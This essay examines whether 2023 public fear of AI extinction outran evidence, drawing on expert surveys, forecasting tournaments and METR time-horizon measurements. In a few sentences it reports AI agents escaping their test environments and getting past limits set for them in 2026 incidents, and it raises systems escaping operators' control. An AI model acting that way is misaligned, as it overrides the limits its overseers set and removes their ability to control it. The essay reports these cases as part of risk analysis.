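One argument that publicity created the fear of 2023 rests on expert estimates of extinction risk and requires no evidence about payments or publicists. Americans became much more worried about AI within a few months, while surveyed researchers and forecasters hardly changed their estimates of how likely extinction was. So, the argument goes, something other than new evidence of danger must have driven the fear.

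The argument could be wrong for two reasons. Expert opinion may have changed in ways that the usual averages miss. Even if it did not, the public may have had good reasons to become more afraid.

### Who argued this in 2023

Nobody could have backed the argument with good figures in 2023, because the main before-and-after comparison of researchers' estimates came out only in January 2024. In 2023, critics mostly asked why the alarm had been so sudden. The Conversation published an article that called the warnings a "fear campaign" in its title and had a section headed "Why the sudden concern?" Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review wrote that in six months public discussion had gone from chatbots' "funny sea shanties" to human extinction.

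The economist Robin Hanson came closest to the full argument. In *AI risk, again*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias on 3 March, before GPT-4 and the pause letter, Hanson (2023) wrote that chatbots had "spooked a great many". He described the feared scenario as very specific, with a single small project finding an innovation so powerful that its system outgrew the rest of the world economy while hiding that it did not share its owners' goals. Hanson accepted that this was possible but thought history gave it little support, since even important innovations have nearly always been small compared with the world economy. In his view, chatbots did not make it more likely, because they were not self-improving agents with hidden intentions. He added that impressive demonstrations had set off a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s.

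Hanson's case rests on the technology and on history, and he does not mention steady expert estimates. He blames the demonstrations for the fear, not donors or companies. Someone can therefore agree with him that the new chatbots did not justify the fear and still think it was spontaneous. His point about agents is weaker now, since companies have built AI agents, some of which got out of their test environments in 2026.

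Other critics granted some new evidence. The day after the extinction statement, Lazar and colleagues wrote that the year's leap in capabilities had perhaps raised the probability that a future system would wipe out humanity, but they objected to making that risk a global priority.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt could not easily have used this argument, because she had already attacked the survey it depends on. Her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* responded to a 2023 video in which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin repeatedly cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers. She pointed out that only 149 people had answered its main question on extinction, that the organisation behind it took money from effective-altruist funders, and that its lead researcher, Katja Grace, believed AI was "decently likely to literally destroy humanity". These are reasonable grounds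 for suspicion, but if the 2022 figures are worthless, their match with the 2023 figures cannot show that expert estimates stayed the same.

### Two surveys, fourteen months apart

AI Impacts, Grace's research group in Berkeley, ran the 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August, finishing almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. It ran the next from 5 to 24 October 2023, after GPT-4 and both open letters. The public became alarmed between the two surveys. The second, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals, compared with 738 participants in the first.

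In the main question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In another version, it asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. It gave each version to a random part of the sample.

All participants also answered a third question, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI would one day exist, then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. They also estimated when HLMI would arrive.

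| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI advances, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 15.7% (149 answers) | 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control, median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 20.5% (162 answers) | 19.4% (661 answers) |
| "Extremely bad" outcome from HLMI, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
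| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving | 2060 | 2047 |

The mean on the main question rose by half a percentage point. That figure is less exact than it looks, because individual answers were scattered widely and the 2022 group was small. The standard deviations were 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023, which gives the difference a standard error of about 1.9 points:

√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.9

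The 95 percent interval for the change therefore runs from about −3.3 to +4.3 points. The average researcher may have become slightly less worried, or may have raised the estimate by as much as a quarter. But the surveys rule out a doubling, and one would expect roughly that large an increase if researchers as a group had become frightened in the spring of 2023 and passed their fear on to everyone else. For loss of control, the same calculation gives a range of about −5.6 to +3.4 points.

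The fall from 48 to 38 percent is harder to attribute to chance. Many more people answered that question, 559 in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, and sampling error alone would account for only four or five points. But the average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly. Because answers moved towards the middle from both ends, the fall does not show that researchers had simply been reassured.

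Because people like to answer in round numbers, a median can also stay at 5 percent even if many individuals move from 2 to 4 percent, or from 10 to 20. But the mean and the spread of the middle half of the answers were almost the same in both years, so there was probably not much movement of that kind. The surveys cannot show how many individuals changed their minds, because AI Impacts questioned a different group each time. If a fifth of the field had become more worried and another fifth less worried, the averages would be about the same.

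### Whether the right people answered

In 2022, AI Impacts invited only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025), reports that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so it is unlikely that the added researchers masked a rise in concern among the original group.

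Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and the bigger dispute is over those who did not. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly, suspected that many researchers unworried about AI had never opened the survey. If so, the 5 percent median would be too high.

Grace, in *FAQ*, gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. Only about one in ten said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest. Researchers who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, as everyone else. Grace accepts that AI-safety researchers were probably keener to take part, and that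 a few people refused because of their opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility of a different bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Her point about people who had given the subject little thought is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the median, but weaker evidence that the median is right, since it means that many of the "experts" had barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Ignorance may have made people complacent, or worried people may have chosen to study safety.

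The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI almost a million times apart, depending on how researchers phrased the question, so 5 percent is not a reliable measurement of the danger. The change between the two years is more trustworthy than either figure, because AI Impacts used the same wording both times and much of any bias would cancel out. Response bias could have hidden a real rise only if worried researchers had become less willing to answer in 2023, relative to their colleagues, just as the subject became famous, which seems unlikely.

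Some critics reject asking for probabilities at all. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked them to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risks, far fewer than named malicious use, other misuse, misinformation or jobs, and 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the question asked by AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, hides how varied researchers' concerns are.

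The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. O'Donovan and colleagues also had a lower response rate than AI Impacts. They report 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited. They asked only once, in 2024, so their results cannot show whether existential worry had grown since 2022, but do give good reason to doubt that it was ever most researchers' main concern.

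Grace ran a third recent round of the AI Impacts survey in 2024, which could help settle whether expert estimates changed. In July 2025, she replied to a forum post asking for newer figures, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (Chalk, 2025), that the 2024 results should be out soon. The journal article that followed in October covers only 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts does not seem to have released the 2024 results since.

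### The forecast that did change

Researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. In 2022, their combined forecast gave it an even chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, that date had moved to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the change among participants who had answered in one of the survey's two formats and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

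Other forecasts moved the same way, though less consistently. The forecast date for the full automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average shift was only one year. The gap of about 70 years between "every task" and "every occupation" is odd, because the two should mean nearly the same thing, and it is a reason not to take any of these dates literally. But the gap also existed in 2022, so it cannot explain why both dates moved.

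Expecting HLMI sooner can raise an expert's estimate of near-term extinction risk without changing her estimate of the total risk. Suppose a researcher is sure that HLMI will arrive eventually and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will kill everyone soon afterward. In 2022 she gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2040, so she puts the risk of extinction by 2040 at 1 percent. In 2023, impressed by GPT-4, she raises the chance of arrival by 2040 to 40 percent. Her estimate of the risk by 2040 doubles to 2 percent, but if a survey asks for the probability that AI ever causes extinction, she still answers 5 percent.

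The two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years had no deadline, so the answers would not have shown a change like hers. In 2023 it added a version limited to the next hundred years, which produced a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. That version has no 2022 figure for comparison, and a century is too long for the answers to reflect a move in the arrival date from 2060 to 2047. Nobody knows whether researchers' estimates of the risk by 2040 rose during 2023, but they probably did, given how far the arrival dates moved.

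The total risk estimate did not rise as well, even though an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. Perhaps researchers did not think the extra years would have helped much, or perhaps governments' new interest in safety reassured them about as much as the shorter timetable worried them. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the public could move further than the experts

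How far new evidence should change a person's view depends on what that person already believed. So even if researchers learned little about extinction risk in 2023, the public could have had reason to learn more. The argument from unchanged estimates relies on the assumption that the public should have learned little too.

Suppose AI will advance either quickly, with a 10 percent risk of extinction, or slowly, with a 1 percent risk. A researcher already thinks quick progress is 80 percent likely, so her overall estimate of the risk is 8.2 percent. A member of the public who has hardly thought about AI thinks quick progress is 10 percent likely, which makes the overall estimate 1.9 percent. GPT-4 then comes out, and both judge that such a model was five times as likely to appear under quick progress as under slow progress.

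The researcher now gives the quick future a probability of about 95 percent, and her estimate of extinction risk rises to 9.6 percent. The member of the public gives it about 36 percent, and his estimate rises to 4.2 percent. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but her estimate has risen by about a sixth while his has more than doubled. A survey the size of AI Impacts' could easily have missed a change as small as hers. A forecaster who had been certain of rapid progress would not have changed her estimate at all, because she already believed what the new model showed.

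The 13-year shift in the forecast date for HLMI weakens this defence of the experts, because the average researcher evidently had not fully expected the progress of 2023. Their answers on extinction therefore stayed steady partly because the question set no deadline, and perhaps also because they believe the danger does not depend much on when HLMI arrives.

In 2023, most Americans also learned what AI researchers thought about extinction risk. As Grace notes, people had often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for calm if true. The figures that reached the public that spring dated from the previous summer, but anyone who had assumed the experts' answer was zero had good reason to become more worried on hearing that the median was 5 percent.

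The survey results were real, but some of the publicity about them was inaccurate and overhyped. To promote the video, Harris posted a picture of a crashed airplane and wrote that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". The question had also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worked out that only 81 people had answered 10 percent or more. In response to complaints about the small numbers, Grace says that AI Impacts chose at random who received each question, so the few who answered should still represent the rest. That is a fair defense of the survey, but it does not excuse Harris's use of the airplane picture.

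Someone who worries about AI only because experts do should put the risk of extinction near the researchers' own estimates, which had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. The Harvard audience of March 2026 gave far higher estimates even before Nate Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares suggest several reasons, including more than two years of progress in AI since the AI Impacts survey, but the audience was self-selected, so its estimates are weak evidence about Americans in general. National polls mostly measure whether people are worried, not what probability they would give, so they can't be used to determine whether the typical American's estimate was higher than the experts'.

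### Hinton and Bengio

The averages contrast with the most famous changes of mind in 2023, those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's as 20 percent. It lists the estimate of Yann LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner, as less than 0.01 percent.

These figures don't show how much the three men's estimates had changed. In May 2023 Hinton publicly took back his old belief that machines smarter than people were decades away. Bengio also concluded that year that human-level AI might be much nearer than he had assumed. A Washington Post report from that May, reposted in Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?*, described some of the field's most respected scientists as "speeding up their own timelines". The average researcher's date for HLMI in the AI Impacts survey also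 came much nearer, but Hinton and Bengio differed from the average researcher in how much more dangerous they thought this made the world.

Grace and colleagues thank Bengio by name as one of the thousands of participants in their 2023 survey. If he was asked the main question, raising his estimate by 15 points would have moved the average of its 1,321 answers by about a hundredth of a point.

Whether he should count for more is a matter of judgement. He and Hinton understand neural networks better than almost anyone, and both had reputations at stake. But LeCun has similar expertise and did not change his mind, and reporters rarely write about the thousands of researchers whose views stay the same. The two conversions are good evidence that a well-informed person could look at the models of 2023 and become alarmed, but poor evidence of how most well-informed people reacted.

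For the public, Hinton's reversal was still a good reason to worry more, even though LeCun's dismissals were a reason to worry somewhat less.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Researchers who build AI may be no better than anyone else at predicting its effects. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people make predictions, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and revised them after reading one another's arguments.

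The institute and its co-author Rose Hadshar report that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. They defined extinction as AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. This definition is much stricter than the AI Impacts wording because it leaves out disempowerment, and the question also set a deadline. Both differences should lower the figures.

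The groups still disagreed after months of argument. The sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go after them. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it would need to succeed only once.

Nobody will be able to score forecasts for 2100 for a long time, so the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who were best at this gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar is cautious about drawing conclusions from this, because superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed such questions together and may just know each other's opinions well.

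The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether estimates changed afterwards. In a follow-up questionnaire, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. These participants therefore thought that the risk within a fixed period depended on how soon AGI arrived. If any of them decided in 2023 that AGI was nearer than they had thought, raising their estimates for 2100 would have been consistent with these answers.

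### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which it surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute can ask the same people a question more than once.

In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later in the spring of 2026, the panelists estimated how much AI would matter by 2040. They used a scale the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18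 to 7.25.

These changes are modest for a period of very fast progress. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11 percent went down by more than that. People who had already allowed for rapid progress would have little reason to change their estimates, and the superforecasters, who began lower than the experts, moved more. The public had begun lower still and barely moved, so a low starting point does not guarantee a large change. People also have to notice and absorb the evidence, which had been front-page news in 2023.

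The scale measures importance, not danger, and 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

In its next round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

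A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, far more than in any war, but still short of extinction. The experts' estimates for extinction would have to be the same or lower. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size, so the two sets of estimates can be compared.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
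|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even for the rapid scenario, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower estimate for 2100 than AI experts gave in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. That supports the claim that informed estimates have stayed roughly level. But the 2022 tournament figure comes from just 30 AI experts, while the 2026 panel includes people from many other fields, who may worry less. The 2022 experts also gave one overall estimate rather than an estimate for a particular scenario.

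The fivefold gap between the panel's two scenarios may matter more than the comparison with 2022. The experts explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Anyone who agrees and sees AI advancing faster than expected should raise their overall estimate of the risk. In the spring of 2023, a person could have done so by following the same reasoning as the panel, without the influence of a public-relations campaign.

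The panel finished before the AI agents' break-outs became public that summer, and expert opinion may have shifted since. In September 2026, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom *The AI Risk Spectrum* had listed at 46 percent, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His statement, like Hinton's in 2023, is about how soon the danger might come.

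Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In October 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35 percent chose something slower than the current speed. The questions differ, and the samples probably do too, so the gap is only a rough sign of growing caution. Wanting to slow down also doesn't imply a higher estimate of extinction risk. A researcher who still puts the risk at 5 percent may want to slow down because there now seem to be fewer years left to reduce it.

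## What the technical record shows about the change in AI

Experts' estimates of extinction risk hardly moved in 2023, but those estimates don't show how much AI itself had changed. If the new chatbots could do much more than older programs, the public had something real to react to, even if it misjudged the danger. Otherwise, it was reacting to novelty or publicity.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

ChatGPT first ran on a model called GPT-3.5. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published both models' scores on the same exams. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4's score would pass in every state that uses the exam, and GPT-3.5's would pass in none. OpenAI estimated that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th percentile of test-takers and GPT-4 at about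 the 90th.

GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking on the bar exam was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training a smaller model for the same exam, describes a reanalysis in which a researcher named Martinez compared GPT-4 with more representative groups of people. Martinez placed it at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of attorneys. OpenAI's comparison with human lawyers was therefore partly hype, but the 85-point gap between its two models' scores does not depend on which people they are compared with.

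The improvement was also uneven. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American students in the tenth grade and below, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's 36. Both scores were below the 37.5 a student would have received for leaving every question blank.

Some of the AI abilities that amazed people in the winter of 2022–23 were older than ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered developers models of the GPT-3.5 generation since March 2022. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave one of them a full practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section. It answered 50.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, and reached a passing rate in evidence and torts. The right answer was among its top two choices 71 percent of the time. Bommarito and Katz concluded that a language model would pass the section in the near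 future, and GPT-4 passed the whole exam less than three months later.

To make ChatGPT, OpenAI mainly added a free web page to an existing model and used people's ratings of its answers to train it to be easier to talk to. Such training seems to add little to what a model knows. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mostly from the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. ChatGPT's release therefore largely revealed an existing ability that most of the public hadn't known about.

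GPT-4, by contrast, could do things no earlier public model could. It was also in use before its official release. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing's chatbot, which had told Kevin Roose in February that it loved him, had been running on an early version of GPT-4. So the first widely read frightening story of the year was about the new model, though Roose was unsettled by its behaviour rather than its exam results.

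### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Predictions written down before the surge are the fairest test of whether AI's progress was surprising, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw something coming. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many such predictions in a 2022 tournament that closed before ChatGPT appeared. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, about half of the participants were superforecasters, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

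By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
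| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The biggest surprise was AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at about 2.3%.

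These questions cover the years up to 2025, which is too broad a period to show what changed in the spring of 2023. But GPT-4 answered 86.4 percent of the MMLU questions correctly when it was released, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5, so much of the gain on that test came before either open letter.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they were not pessimistic about all new technology. They expected too much of green energy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

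These results don't show which group was right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This weakens the case for dismissing the danger because the best forecasters do, or for believing in it because the sceptics misjudged the Olympiad. However, only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so the result provides little evidence on whether people who are good at predicting AI worry more.

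### From four minutes to 27 hours

Models eventually score so high on most exams that the results no longer distinguish between them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which can keep rising. Its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long the successful attempts take. They then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

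On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-3, released in 2020, had a horizon of 9 seconds. GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds in 2022, and GPT-4 reached about five minutes in 2023. The horizon grew fourfold in the 22 months before GPT-3.5 and ninefold in the year after it. METR calculated these figures later, so they could not have influenced anyone in 2023, but they support the impression many people had then that AI was suddenly improving faster.

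METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives revised estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes |

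In March 2025, METR's first paper on time horizons reported that the horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That is more than 400 times GPT-4's horizon, although GPT-4 was measured on different tasks.

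A horizon of 27 hours describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works unattended. The AI usually finishes the task much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and that ordinary jobs are messier than the tests.

The exact figures are uncertain because METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its 2026 set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the current time horizons.

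The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model that can do the short ones can soon do the long ones. Much of the apparent progress in the two years after GPT-4 was therefore easier to achieve than it looks on a chart, but the later rise from one hour to 27 hours was not made easier in this way.

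### Forecasts of the time horizon

Even people who follow this measure closely have had trouble keeping up. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while some panelists were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

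In January 2026, when the longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". But November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR obtained it on different tasks. A reader who extrapolated from the 12-hour result alone would probably have predicted too high a figure.

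### Benchmarks, ordinary work and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, have long argued that test scores are a poor guide to AI's effects. In March 2023 they objected to the excitement over GPT-4's bar exam result because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that even a real jump in capability changes society slowly, because someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. In dangerous fields such as medicine, testing and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to spread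 over decades, which would leave time to notice and correct failures.

Recent evidence supports their distinction between tests and work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks done by staff at the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is good. Even so, the newest models' designs had improved in a year from "clearly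 below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares projections based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use among their own staff. For September he projected a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI could rely on AI for tasks of about 12 minutes and Google for tasks of about 9 minutes.

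Naam's benchmark figure is an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability. If he had used the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured in May, the gap with OpenAI would have been about fifteenfold. That is still very large, and it should make people cautious about using a time horizon to forecast what AI will do in an office.

The slow-adoption argument is weakest for AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish it. In a heavily redacted November 2026 study, METR suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, capabilities could advance quickly while hospitals and law firms are still writing their policies. Naam's figures are a partial answer, since they come from inside two AI companies. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

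Slow adoption also offers little protection against some kinds of harm. It limits the damage from a faulty program that hospitals might otherwise install everywhere, but a criminal who uses AI to break into computers, or a system that escapes its operators' control, can do harm before anyone else adopts the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can use AI too, and that companies should build protections that work even when a model misbehaves. They and the alarmed researchers disagree mainly about whether those protections would hold against a much more capable system.

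### Claims from 2023 in hindsight

The evidence mostly counts against commentators who played down the technology in 2023. Meredith Whittaker was broadly right that companies had built the new models with more data and parameters, but wrong if she meant that this approach would achieve little. Matteo Wong's description of GPT-4 as an incremental improvement is hard to reconcile with a ninefold rise in a year. Marc Andreessen gave an assurance that people control AI as they do any other technology, but in several security incidents in 2026, AI agents got past the limits set for them.

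Robin Hanson's reasoning about chatbots gave little indication of how soon companies would build agents that help with AI research. But he also thought it improbable that one small project would suddenly outgrow the world economy, and that has not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the bar exam has held up best among the sceptical claims, because AI models still combine strong test results with disappointing work.

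Among the alarmed, Geoffrey Hinton looks right to have abandoned his old forecast that machines would take 30 to 50 years to surpass people, although nobody has yet built one that does so at everything. The pause letter described AI systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". That was premature for a model whose horizon was under four minutes, but it is much closer to the truth now. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if someone built superhuman AI with roughly the methods of the time. Human survival since 2023 therefore barely tests his prediction, and better chatbots don't confirm it.

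Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge and shared the alarm, warned fellow advocates in 2023 that their outreach might have succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. In that case, he wrote, the public would see useful products and familiar harms but no catastrophe, and by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would start to look silly. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and people would be harder to persuade just as the real danger approached. He urged advocates to say plainly that they did not know when such AI would arrive.

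Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would dismiss the earlier warnings. They have been right so far, since capabilities grew faster than most forecasters expected and alarm was greater in September 2026 than in 2023. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's date is still more than a year away, and his concern also applies to every later warning. Advocates who now give the public a short deadline risk the same loss of trust if it passes uneventfully.

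### Why capability is not risk

A time horizon measures whether a model can complete a task. For AI to cause human extinction, a sufficiently capable system would have to exist, it would have to act against people or help someone who did, and every safeguard would have to fail. Improvements in capability directly affect only the first condition.

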